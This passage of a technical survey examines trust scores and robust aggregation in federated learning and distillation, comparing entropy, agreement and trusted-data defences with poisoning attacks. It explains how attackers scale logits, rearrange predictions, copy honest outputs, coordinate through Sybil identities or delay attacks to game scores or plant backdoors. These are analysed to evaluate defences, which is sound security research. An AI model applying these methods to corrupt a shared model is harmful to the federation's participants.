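$B_w$ bounds the bias, meaning systematic errors such as guesses about unfamiliar classes. The second term bounds the variance, where $\sigma^2$ is a bound on the variance of each client's errors and $\rho_c$ is a bound on the correlation between clients' errors. Equal weights for 20 clients give $\chi=0.05$, while splitting all the weight equally between two clients gives $\chi=0.5$. If $\rho_c=0.2$, this change raises the variance term from $0.24\sigma^2$ to $0.60\sigma^2$, so it helps only if the squared bias falls by more than $0.36\sigma^2$.

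The experiments fit this explanation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for 20 clients, averaged over three runs, by the share of all classes each client had. Each cell lists the accuracy for plain averaging, density weights with $\tau=1$, and smoothed weights with $\tau=0.25$. Yahoo Answers is a collection of questions sorted into ten topics.

| Classes per client | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Yahoo Answers |
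|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.7 / 39.5 / 38.3 | 52.7 / 59.8 / 60.9 | 49.6 / 56.5 / 56.7 |
| 30% | 41.9 / 59.4 / 61.0 | 59.9 / 62.1 / 63.3 | 55.8 / 57.9 / 59.6 |
| 40% | 56.8 / 64.7 / 67.5 | 64.0 / 63.4 / 64.8 | 56.4 / 58.5 / 58.8 |
| 50% | 65.3 / 69.0 / 71.4 | 66.8 / 64.9 / 66.2 | 58.9 / 59.7 / 60.0 |
| 70% | 72.6 / 71.2 / 73.9 | 69.1 / 66.8 / 67.9 | 61.2 / 61.2 / 61.6 |
| 90% | 75.4 / 73.2 / 75.0 | 69.4 / 67.7 / 68.4 | 61.9 / 62.0 / 62.1 |

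The weights helped most when each client had few classes. Plain averaging did better on CIFAR-10 when clients had 90% of the classes, and on CIFAR-100 when they had 50% or more. It beat the smoothed weights by at most 1.2 points, so using them where they aren't needed does little harm.

Kovalchuk and colleagues didn't test attackers or wrong labels, or compare their weights with entropy weights. Clients also supply their own density models, which makes the weights easy to manipulate. In a ten-class task, a client that halves all its logits and refits its density model still predicts the same classes, but its density rises by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Even with $\tau=0.25$, its weight relative to the others rises 5.7-fold. Honest clients whose logits differ in scale could get unequal weights for the same reason.

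### A separate weight for every class

Bilbeisi and colleagues did compare their method, CRAD, with entropy weights. It has no server. Each client runs its peers' models on its own data and learns from their combined predictions. For each class, it does the following:

1. It discards peers with fewer training examples of the class than the median peer, or than the 20th percentile in one experiment.
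2. It calculates a weighted consensus on the probability of the class and discards peers whose distance from it is above the median.
3. It takes a weighted average of the remaining predictions.

The weights come from each peer's accuracy $a$ on its own $n$ validation examples of the class:

$$\tilde a=\frac{an+2}{n+4},\qquad w=\frac{1}{\tilde a(1-\tilde a)/(n+4)+\epsilon}.$$

This is the inverse of the estimated variance of the accuracy, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. More validation examples make the estimate more precise and raise the weight.

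The formula can protect a specialist. Suppose one of nine peers has 50 validation examples of a class and 90% accuracy on them, while the other eight have no examples of the class at all. The median number of training examples is zero, so all nine pass the first step. The specialist has a weight of about 479 and the others have 16 each, which gives the specialist 79% of the total. The specialist therefore largely determines the consensus and passes the second step too.

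A client with consistently flipped labels could get the same weight, because it measures its accuracy against those labels. The formula also gives 10% accuracy the same weight as 90%, since both have the same variance. If $n=100$, that weight is 2.4 times the weight for 50% accuracy. Bilbeisi and colleagues acknowledge that the weight rewards decisiveness instead of correctness. They rely on the agreement filter to remove confidently wrong peers, which can work only if those peers are a minority. Like SD-CSFL's percentile band, the filter also rejects honest clients when no client is corrupted. With nine peers and no ties, its first step keeps five and its second keeps three.

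In tests with ten clients and strongly non-IID data, CRAD had the highest accuracy on each dataset's standard test set.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Entropy weights | CRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| PathMNIST | 87.6% | 86.4% | 89.4% |

Entropy weights barely improved on equal weights and did worse on PathMNIST. On the rarest CIFAR-10 class, CRAD reached about 56% accuracy, against 47% for both alternatives. The agreement filter without the accuracy weights did no better than a plain average on rare classes, so the gain came mainly from the weights. Bilbeisi and colleagues included no corrupted clients. They also used a single random seed, so the small difference on CIFAR-10 is uncertain.

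### Correcting labels instead of removing clients

*OCT-FedSIR* (Gholami, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong labels on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina's layers. The researchers warn that "an unusual client is not necessarily an unreliable client", because a clinic's mix of diseases can change its model as much as labelling errors do.

Their method therefore checks how well each client's labels separate its own images. The client trains a model and finds the main direction of the model's internal feature vectors for each labelled class. Wrong labels mix diseases within a class, making the directions of different classes more similar. The method sorts clients into two groups by this similarity and treats the group with more distinct classes as clean. Each client first balances its classes so a common disease doesn't dominate the comparison.

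The server keeps the suspected clients. It uses features from the clean group to propose new labels for the suspected clients' images, and changes a label only when two separate tests select the same disease. It also multiplies a suspected client's weight by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between its parameters and those of the nearest clean client, scaled to a maximum of 1. The most distant client therefore keeps 37% of its usual weight before the server rescales the weights to sum to one.

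Gholami and colleagues tested 117 combinations of dataset, label noise and differences between clients, with corrupted labels on 60% to 90% of clients. Average accuracy was 86.7% with the full method, which keeps suspected clients, 77.4% when the server removed them, and 64.0% with FedAvg. Relabelling mattered most, as accuracy fell to 79.5% without it but only to 86.2% without the distance-based weights. However, removing suspected clients gave higher accuracy on one dataset when clients differed most and many labels were wrong in a consistent way.

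The method identified every corrupted client and flagged no honest ones, but several features of the tests make this result less reassuring:

- Most clients were corrupted in every test, so removing them discarded most of the data. Removal would cost less in a federation with one bad client in ten.
- Like CAD, the method always looks for two groups, and the researchers didn't test it on a federation without corruption.
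- A client that swaps two diseases completely still has distinct classes and could pass as clean. The tests corrupted at most 90% of the labels in a class.

Relabelling corrected 77.2% of the corrupted labels and made 3.5% of the correct ones wrong. These figures come from clients with corrupted labels, so they don't show how much damage relabelling would do at an honest specialist that the server had flagged by mistake.

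### Comparing a client with its own past

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, avoid comparisons between clients altogether. They expect an honest client's updates to stay consistent over time, even if its data are unusual, while attackers who optimise each update change direction erratically. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. After each update, the server subtracts

$$0.1\,\bigl(1-\cos(u_t,u_{t-1})+\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert\bigr),$$

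where $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ are the client's latest two updates. If their cosine similarity is negative, the score drops to zero and the server excludes the client permanently. Otherwise, the server looks for gaps in the distribution of scores and uses only the clients above the highest gap.

When 20% of clients were attackers, using six attacks that manipulate updates, KeTS beat Krum, FLTrust and two other defences. Without attackers, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of FedAvg's on three datasets and 1.1 points lower on CIFAR-10, so it didn't lose much useful data to false alarms.

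Clients with flipped labels defeat the approach because their updates are consistent. Gangwal and colleagues concede that these clients "appear benign". Under label flipping on Fashion-MNIST, KeTS reached 60.5% accuracy, while the median reached 69.2%. An extended version reached 72.2% by also discarding updates that differ too much from the previous shared update. Discarding those updates brings back the risk of excluding unusual honest clients, and the extension also assumes that most clients are honest.

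The basic rule can also penalize clients that improve. When simulated attackers stopped attacking and trained honestly, the change of direction reduced their scores to zero. The same could happen to a hospital that corrects a large batch of wrong labels halfway through training. Gangwal and colleagues also note that an excluded client may have most of the examples of a class.

### Exclusion or a lower weight

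Whether to exclude a flagged client or only lower its weight depends on how much harm each error would do. Let $p$ be the probability that the client is honest, $b$ the benefit of including an honest client, and $c$ the harm of including a corrupted one. Including the client is worthwhile when $pb>(1-p)c$. If an honest specialist would do ten times as much good as a careless labeller would do harm, the server should keep a flagged client unless $p$ is below about 9%. If a corrupted client is likely to carry a backdoor that does ten times as much harm as an honest client does good, the server should exclude a flagged client unless $p$ is above about 91%.

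Reducing a client's weight makes sense when the harm from including it grows faster with weight than the benefit does. If both grow in proportion to weight, either full inclusion or exclusion is always at least as good as a reduced weight. The harm from wrong labels often grows faster than the benefit, because other clients' updates can outweigh those of a mislabelling client with a small weight. A reduced weight helps less against a backdoor, because honest clients have no images with the trigger to counteract it.

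Overall accuracy can hide the harm of excluding a specialist client. If a rare disease appears in 1% of test scans, a model that never recognises it loses at most one percentage point of accuracy. Many differences between defences are larger than that, so a method can score best in a comparison and still miss every case of the disease. Tests should therefore report accuracy for each class and how often the server rejects the same honest client.

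Accuracy is only one kind of contribution. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored clients by how much they improved the shared model's accuracy, fairness between groups, stability under random noise and resistance to manipulated inputs. With 20 clients, the rank correlations between the accuracy scores and the other scores were between −0.08 and 0.08. With four clients, they ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. Pejo warns that rewards based only on accuracy may penalise clients who make the model more trustworthy. Some of the correlations may be weak because the scores are noisy, especially where clients had similar data.

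In a federation of ten hospitals, the server's operator can ask an expert to check 20 disputed scans before excluding any hospital. Such checks are rarely possible with thousands of phones, so the server has to rely on an estimate of $p$, which it can't get from the clients' predictions alone.

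## How can an attacker earn a high trust score?

Most of the corrupted clients described so far trained on bad data or sent damaging updates without trying to influence their scores. An attacker who knows how the server computes a score can aim for a high one directly, most easily when the client itself supplies the number.

### Scores that clients report themselves

In Ho's study of infant movements, each hospital reported its own entropy, and the server weighted the hospital in inverse proportion to it. Suppose three hospitals with equally large datasets all have an entropy of 0.10. If one reports 0.01 instead, its weight rises from 33% to 83%, although its model hasn't changed. CAD also relies on self-reported confidence, so it has the same weakness.

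Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, try to recognise false reports by how they change over time. In their method, FL-LTD, each client reports its training loss $\ell_t$ in every round $t$, and the server computes the relative change

$$\Delta_t=\frac{|\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}+\epsilon}.$$

The server flags a client as suspicious if its change is very large. It also flags a client whose change is very small while the loss is still high, since that client may not be training at all. The server lowers a suspicious client's weight for a fixed number of rounds and restores it if later reports look normal.

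The researchers tested FL-LTD on MNIST, with non-IID data split among five clients, one of which falsified its loss. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain FedAvg.

This comparison is hard to interpret because FedAvg doesn't use the reported loss, so a client that only misreports its loss can't damage the average. The paper doesn't explain what else lowered the accuracy to 41%. The defence would also miss an attacker that reported losses of 2.0, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, falling by 10% per round as an honest client's might, while sending arbitrary parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues leave colluding attackers to future work.

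### Confidence without correct answers

If the server computes entropy itself, clients can't misreport it, but they can still make their predictions more confident. The simplest way is to multiply all logits by a factor $\eta$. The entropy $H$ of the resulting probabilities changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the original logits under those probabilities. Since a variance can't be negative, a larger factor always lowers the entropy unless all logits are equal. The order of the classes stays the same.

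For example, a badly trained model might give a picture of a cat the logits 1.0 for cat, 1.2 for dog and 0 for ship. It wrongly predicts dog with a probability of 47% and a normalised entropy of 0.91. Multiplying the logits by 10 or 50 doesn't change the prediction, but a factor of 10 raises the probability of dog to 88% and lowers the entropy to 0.33, and a factor of 50 lowers the entropy to below 0.001.

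The attacker can also multiply its logits by a factor that gives its predictions the same average entropy as an honest client's. SD-CSFL's percentile band, which rejects unusually confident clients, would then offer no protection. Running the uploaded models on the server doesn't help either, because the attacker can multiply the parameters of its model's final layer by the same factor.

*Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024) describes an attack that combines wrong predictions with scaling. The attacker trains a classifier on public data to learn which classes the model treats as similar. For each class, the attacker then rearranges the logits to destroy these similarities, gives the least likely class the largest logit, and multiplies all the logits by a factor above 1.

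Scaling is especially harmful if the server averages raw logits, as it does in all three methods that Yu and colleagues attacked. Suppose nine clients send the logits 4, 0 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, and an attacker sends 0, 0 and 40. The averages are 3.6, 0 and 4, so the attacker alone has changed the answer from cat to ship. If clients had to send probabilities instead, the attacker could raise the average for ship to only 12%, and cat would still average 87%.

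In tests on MNIST, the attack substantially lowered the accuracy of all three methods when 30% of clients were malicious. One of the methods, DS-FL, sharpens the averaged prediction to lower its entropy. This reduced the damage when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, but not at 30%. Sharpening raises the probability of the class that already has the highest one, so it helps only while honest clients determine that class.

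### FDLA and PCFDLA

An attacker can also give wrong answers without changing the entropy of its predictions. *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes FDLA, which rearranges a client's own confidence values. The most likely class gets the lowest value, and every other class gets the value of the class ranked just above it. A prediction of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for cat, dog and ship becomes 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Entropy doesn't depend on which class has which probability, so the two predictions have the same entropy.

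Tang and colleagues simulated 50 clients with non-IID data. On SVHN, average accuracy under basic federated distillation fell from 78.7% with no attackers to 71.1% with 10% attackers, 65.3% with 20% and 58.2% with 30%. But these averages include the attackers' own models, which also learn from the wrong answers. If the attackers' models fell to 10% accuracy and the honest clients lost nothing, the averages would be 71.8%, 65.0% and 58.1%, almost the same as those reported.

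A follow-up paper supports this explanation. In *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the honest clients' accuracy separately and found that FDLA barely affected it. On SVHN, their accuracy was between 65.7% and 68.5% under attack, compared with 66.5% without an attack.

The follow-up's own attack, PCFDLA, was much more harmful. The attacker trains normally but gives the second most likely class a chosen value $S$ and every other class $-S$. With ten classes and $S=5$, softmax gives that class a probability of 99.96%, and the normalised entropy is 0.002. The table shows the honest clients' accuracy in per cent under basic federated distillation. CINIC-10 is a larger image dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10.

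| Dataset | No attack | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 30% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 66.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 45.2 | 41.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 32.1 |

On SVHN, the attack did more damage with 20% attackers than with 30%, so the individual figures are uncertain. The attack also sends negative values, which can't be probabilities. Raising $S$ made the attack more harmful, as one would expect if the server averages raw logits.

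Neither paper tested a trust score, but we can calculate the effect on entropy weights. Suppose nine honest clients each have a normalised entropy of 0.2 and one PCFDLA attacker has 0.002. If weights are proportional to $1/H$, the attacker gets 92% of the total. If they are proportional to $e^{-H}$, it gets 12%, which is still more than an equal share of 10%. Entropy weighting therefore makes PCFDLA worse. It also doesn't defend against FDLA, because an FDLA attacker keeps the weight it would have had with honest predictions.

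Divergence would be more useful, because attackers with accurate models upload predictions that contradict those of honest clients on most inputs. Tang and colleagues call PCFDLA stealthy because the attackers' models resemble the victims' models. But the attackers falsify only what they upload, so their models would look normal anyway. A server that compares the uploaded predictions could detect the difference.

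### The limit on a client's influence

A client that sends parameters can take over a plain average, as in the earlier example where one client sent 41. Roux and colleagues show why probabilities limit the damage. If a share $\alpha$ of clients is malicious, the server trains on the average

$$\bar Y=(1-\alpha)\,\bar Y_{\mathcal H}+\alpha\,\bar Y_{\mathcal B},$$

where $\bar Y_{\mathcal H}$ is the honest clients' mean prediction and $\bar Y_{\mathcal B}$ is the attackers'. The attackers therefore move the average by $\alpha(\bar Y_{\mathcal B}-\bar Y_{\mathcal H})$. Two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so one attacker among ten can move the average by at most 0.14, whatever it sends.

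For the usual loss functions, the error in the server's gradient is proportional to this shift. Roux and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps of gradient descent, the server's model is close to a stationary point, where the gradient of the training objective without attackers is zero. The remaining error is of order $1/T+\alpha^2L^2$, where $L$ depends on the probe data and the model's parameters during training. Halving the share of attackers, $\alpha$, cuts the second term to a quarter. The theorem doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since $L$ may be large and a stationary point may be a poor model.

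In a test with 20 clients on CINIC-10, FedAvg's accuracy collapsed when 10% of clients sent random noise instead of parameters. With federated distillation, accuracy fell by only about three points when 45% of clients sent random labels.

Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) found in *HYDRA-FL* that distillation techniques meant to help with non-IID data can increase the damage from model poisoning. Their finding concerns clients that send poisoned models, so it doesn't contradict a limit that applies when clients send only probabilities.

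Attackers can still change an answer without moving the average very far. If they all give a probability of 1 to the same wrong class, that class overtakes the honest clients' top class when

$$p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{wrong}}<\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where both probabilities come from the honest clients' mean. With 10% attackers, the honest clients' preference must be weaker than 11 percentage points. With 45%, it can be as strong as 81 points. This is why PCFDLA's choice of the runner-up is effective, since the runner-up has the smallest gap to close.

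### LMA, CPA and ExpGuard

Roux and colleagues designed two attacks that stay within this limit. The Loss Maximization Attack (LMA) assigns a probability of 1 to the class with the lowest probability in the honest clients' predictions. The Class Prior Attack (CPA) assigns it to the class least similar to the honest clients' top class, for example dog when they predict ship. CPA gets these similarities from a pretrained model. Roux and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a real attacker but useful for estimating the worst case.

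Both attacks send predictions with zero entropy, so a server that trusted low entropy would give the attackers the highest scores. Defences based on agreement do better. Roux and colleagues compared three of them:

- The geometric median is the prediction with the smallest total distance to all the clients' predictions.
- Cronus, a defence from 2019, finds the direction in which clients' predictions vary most and discards the most extreme ones until half remain.
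- ExpGuard, their own defence, gives each client an outlier score over the whole probe dataset and remembers it between rounds.

ExpGuard updates client $i$'s weight $p_i$ by

$$p_i\leftarrow p_i\,e^{-\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the client's outlier score. In the most effective version, the score is the client's distance from the others along the direction of greatest variation. Small differences add up. If each of 11 honest clients scores 0.1 per round and each of nine attackers scores 0.5, the attackers' share of the weight falls from 45% to 1.5% after ten rounds.

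The table gives accuracy in per cent with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. Without attackers, accuracy was 80.2% on CINIC-10, 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 69.0% on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photos.

| Dataset and attack | Plain average | Geometric median | Cronus | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random labels | 76.9 | 79.3 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| CINIC-10, LMA | 54.6 | 75.0 | 71.1 | 77.4 |
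| CINIC-10, CPA | 45.9 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 84.6 | 85.4 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, LMA | 73.4 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10, CPA | 68.4 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
| Clothing1M, LMA | 40.3 | 58.3 | 61.4 | 68.3 |
| Clothing1M, CPA | 33.7 | 58.4 | 43.9 | 68.5 |

CPA probably does more damage than random labels because the attackers give the same wrong class to every image that the honest clients recognise as a ship, so the server's model can learn the error as a rule. This consistency also makes the attackers easy to detect, and ExpGuard recovered most of the lost accuracy in every case.

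### Copying honest predictions

LMA and CPA are not designed to avoid detection, so Roux and colleagues developed Hiding in Plain Sight (HIPS), which restricts an attacker to weighted averages of the honest clients' predictions for each input. Within that range, the most harmful choice is always an exact copy of one honest client's prediction. The attackers therefore find the honest client that made the worst mistake on each input and copy its prediction.

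No agreement score can be used to distinguish the copies from the original on a single input. The server has a better chance of identifying an attacker over many inputs, because an attacker copies the worst answer every time, while an honest client rarely gives the worst answer on all of them. The table shows ExpGuard's percentage accuracy when nine of 20 clients are malicious.

| Dataset | No attackers | LMA | LMA with HIPS | CPA | CPA with HIPS |
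|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 | 80.2 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.7 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 46.4 |

HIPS did the most damage on CIFAR-100, but that test is the least realistic because Roux and colleagues used the same images as private data and probe data.

Roux and colleagues found that plain averaging withstands HIPS slightly better than ExpGuard does. Under CPA with HIPS, plain averaging reached 63.4% accuracy and ExpGuard reached 57.7% on what appears to be Clothing1M (the paper seems to have swapped two dataset headings). This is probably because all nine attackers copy the same prediction, so ExpGuard can treat them as a reliable group and reduce the weight of more accurate clients.

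ExpGuard is still a better choice than plain averaging when the server's operator doesn't know which of the two attacks to expect. Under CPA without HIPS, plain averaging reached only 33.7% accuracy on Clothing1M, compared with 68.5% for ExpGuard. ExpGuard's worse result across the two attacks was 57.7%.

These experiments used IID data, so honest clients made similar predictions and HIPS attackers had few serious mistakes to copy. In a non-IID federation, attackers could copy the confident but wrong prediction that a client with no ships in its training data makes for a ship image. ExpGuard would also be riskier for honest specialists there. After ten rounds, a specialist that scores 0.3 per round while the others score 0.1 would have only 14% as much weight as another honest client.

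If attackers see only the averages that the server returns, they have less to copy. An attacker could still repeat the previous average on most inputs to earn a high agreement score, then submit false predictions for the few inputs it wants to target.

The 2025 reputation method FLARE (not the voting defence) comes with a related test attack on parameter updates, called Statistical Mimicry. The attacker mixes honest updates with artificial noise and a small, persistent drift in one direction. If honest updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 per round, a drift of 0.2 is hard to notice in a single round. After 100 rounds, the drift adds up to 20, while the accumulated random variation has a standard deviation of only 10.

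### Attackers who coordinate

Colluders can outvote honest clients if they are numerous enough or if the honest clients differ too much from each other. A limit on each client's weight doesn't stop a Sybil attack, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes as a way to multiply an attacker's influence through fake identities. If a federation has 60 honest phones, an attacker can gain a majority by running 61 fake ones on a single computer.

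Researchers often exclude this threat from their tests. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) assumes the server can verify every client's identity, and it doesn't test fake identities or backdoors. Its attackers relabel each class as the next one and train normally, without adapting to the trust score.

Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, studied attackers who do adapt. In their attack, Fed-ADR, malicious clients send their parameter updates to a coordinating server, which knows the federation's defence but can't see the honest clients' updates. It estimates what honest updates look like from the malicious clients' own updates before manipulation. It then generates many candidate updates, tests each one against its own copy of the defence, and picks the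 one with the highest value of

$$\text{attackers accepted}+\text{honest clients flagged}-\lambda\times\text{attackers flagged}.$$

The first two terms are rates, the third is a count over the types of attack that the defence looks for, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty. The second term shows that an attacker can also gain trust without raising its own score, by making honest clients look worse. The server then excludes those clients, and the attacker's share of the total rises.

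Shaaban and colleagues tested the attack against several defences, including MUD-HoG, which examines the history of each client's updates. When 10% of clients were malicious, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 91.4% to 67.5% on MNIST, from 83.9% to 68.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 69.9% to 10%, the level of random guessing, on CIFAR-10. In the worst MNIST result they highlight, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 9.2%. When more than 30% of clients were malicious, none of the defences they compared could detect the attack.

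The experiments concern parameter updates, but an attacker could use the same approach against scores based on predictions. In federated distillation, the attacker already has the probe data and can calculate the entropy of any candidate prediction exactly. It can estimate how far the candidate diverges from honest clients' predictions by training a few models honestly and comparing the candidate with their predictions. These estimates would be most accurate when clients have similar data, which is also when agreement scores work best.

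### Good behaviour on the probe data

A backdoored model can behave like an honest client's model on probe inputs without the trigger. Attackers can also adjust their data and parameters to make their updates resemble those of honest clients, as *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2025) explains.

Researchers measure an attack's success partly by how well it preserves the model's ordinary performance. *DOPA* (2025), which studies backdoors planted by as few as one client in a federation of 100, measures stealth by how little the attack changes the shared model's accuracy on the main task. An attacker who optimises for this also tends to get good entropy and agreement scores, since both depend on ordinary inputs.

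Even if the server guessed the trigger and added a few triggered images to the probe data, the attacker's score would hardly change. JS divergence can't exceed 0.69, so if one probe image in 1,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor raises the client's mean divergence by at most 0.0007. For comparison, the honest clients in the earlier five-client example had mean divergences of about 0.1.

Pure federated distillation gives some protection against backdoors. Honest clients never receive the attacker's parameters, so a backdoor can reach them only through the attacker's predictions on probe inputs. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, the attacker has no direct way to teach the other clients a response to it.

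Methods that use a client's predictions to decide how much weight to give its parameters lack this protection, because the parameters can carry the backdoor. Roux and colleagues describe one such method, Federated Robust Adaptive Distillation, which gives a client's parameters more weight if its predictions agree with the majority.

A backdoor without an artificial trigger can still spread through predictions. For example, an attacker might want the shared model to classify striped shirts as sweaters. If 1% of the probe images show striped shirts, the attacker can label those as sweaters and answer honestly on the other 99%, which raises its mean divergence by at most 0.007. If 10% of the clients are attackers, they change the top class of the averaged prediction only where the honest clients favor shirt over sweater by less than 11 percentage points. A high trust score gives the attackers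 more weight, so they can change more answers.

### Trust built up before an attack

Keeping a score from round to round makes it less sensitive to chance, but an attacker can behave well until it has earned enough trust and then attack. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) mentions this weakness of reputation systems.

How much an attack lowers a client's score depends on how the server updates the score. With a moving average like Tri-LLM's, the server might keep 90% of the old score and take 10% from the current round. If honest behaviour earns 1 and an attack earns 0, one attack lowers a fully trusted client's score by only a tenth. A client that attacks in every tenth round keeps between 85% and 94% of an honest client's score indefinitely.

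ExpGuard's weights reflect more past rounds, but a late attack can still be effective. In the earlier example, nine attackers who behave honestly for nine rounds start the tenth with the same individual weights as the honest clients. If they then attack and receive outlier scores of 0.5, while the honest clients receive 0.1, their share of the total weight falls only from 45% to 35%. Larger outlier scores would reduce their share more in a single round.

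The last round matters especially in FedDistill. Roux and colleagues found that the server's model learned better if it started from scratch in every round, so the final model depends directly on the final predictions. An attacker who knows when training ends needs to send false predictions only in the last round. LMA, CPA and HIPS choose predictions without regard to timing, so results for these attacks don't show how well ExpGuard would handle this strategy.

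An attacker may also benefit from having no history. If new clients start with a weight of 1 and an honest client has scored 0.1 in each of ten rounds, the newcomer has 2.7 times the honest client's weight. Roux and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that attackers can't change identity between rounds.

In one of Fed-ADR's tests, the attackers waited until round 10 before attacking a federation protected by MUD-HoG. Accuracy had been improving normally, then collapsed as soon as the attack began. With 10% of clients malicious and one moderately non-IID split of the data, accuracy had fallen to 10% by round 11. The server's record of the attackers' earlier updates didn't prevent the collapse, but Shaaban and colleagues don't isolate the effect of waiting, so the attackers' honest record may not have helped them.

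## Which changes make a trust score harder to game?

Colluders can raise each other's agreement scores, and any client can make its own predictions more confident. Both tricks become less useful if the server checks clients against trusted data. The server can also test models on inputs that attackers can't predict, or score clients over many rounds instead of one. These changes have drawbacks, and they are harder to apply if the federation hides individual clients' messages from the server.

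### A small trusted dataset

To give the server a reference that attackers can't influence, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, had it train on a small, clean dataset of its own, sometimes with fewer than 100 examples. FLTrust compares each client's update $g_i$ with the server's own update $g_0$, counts negative similarities as zero and combines the updates:

$$TS_i=\max\bigl(0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\bigr),\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i.$$

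The last fraction rescales every update to the length of the server's update, so a client can't gain influence by sending a huge one. Colluding clients can't raise each other's scores either, because the formula doesn't compare clients with each other.

Cao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew this formula and every honest client's update, and optimised their own updates against the formula. When 60% of clients were malicious, the error rate on MNIST was 4%, the same as for FedAvg without attackers. However, all clients' data in that test followed the same distribution.

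The score becomes less reliable when clients' data differ from the server's. Suppose most honest updates are 40° from the server's update, while a specialist hospital's is 80° from it. Their scores are 0.77 and 0.17, so the hospital's update gets less than a quarter of the usual weight. An update at 90° or more would get no weight.

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) groups clients with similar data. Each group has an intermediate server, called a fog node, which runs FLTrust with its own trusted dataset. A central server then combines the groups' updates without scoring them.

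The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, half of each client's images came from one class, and clients with the same main class formed a group. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the central server uses FedAvg. In the Krum and Trim attacks, malicious clients send updates optimised against two older defences, and in the scaling attack they enlarge an update that contains a backdoor.

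| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Krum attack | 32.1 | 48.4 |
| Trim attack | 32.6 | 51.7 |
| Scaling attack | 50.4 | 52.1 |

FoggyTrust's gains under the Krum and Trim attacks are large, but it did worse than FLTrust under label flipping. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that a fog node with only ten clients has less room for error than a server with 100.

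FoggyTrust also needs more trusted data, since ten groups with 100 examples each require 1,000 labelled examples. When the researchers instead divided 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.3% to 78.8% even without an attack. The server must also know which clients belong together. The researchers grouped clients by their known main class, which a real server can't see. An attacker that could choose its clients' groups might concentrate them in one.

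In a test with wildlife photographs from three African habitats, FoggyTrust's local references helped against the Trim attack, which lowered its accuracy from 64.6% to 60.3% and FLTrust's from 63.8% to 43.0%. But plain FedAvg, which doesn't use trust scores, was the most accurate method with and without attacks.

### Scoring an update by its effect

An update can point in an unusual direction and still improve the model. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, therefore score each update by how much it lowers the model's loss on trusted data. Their method, BANT, calculates

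$$\theta_i=\hat f(x^t)-\hat f(x^t-\gamma g_i),\qquad \omega_i^t=(1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1}+\beta\,\frac{\max(\theta_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\theta_j,0)}.$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trial function, the average loss on the server's labelled trial data. $x^t$ is the current parameters, $g_i$ is the client's gradient, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the weight $\omega_i$ changes. The server ignores any update that fails to lower the trial loss in the current round, even if the client has a high weight from earlier rounds.

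Suppose the trial loss is 1.00. Client A's update would lower it to 0.90 and client B's to 0.95, while three attackers' updates would raise it. A gets two thirds of the new credit, B gets one third and the attackers get nothing, although they are the majority.

Molodtsov and colleagues' theory requires only one honest participant, and the server fills that role. BANT relies on clean, labelled data that resemble the clients' data rather than on an honest majority. The researchers used 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 recordings from a public collection for a federation of five hospitals that detects heart abnormalities.

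The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten clients. Sign-flipping attackers send the opposite of their real gradient, and inner-product attackers send the honest average multiplied by −0.5. SimBANT is a variant that scores predictions.

| Attack and share of attackers | No defence | Best of eight rivals | BANT | SimBANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 90.9 |
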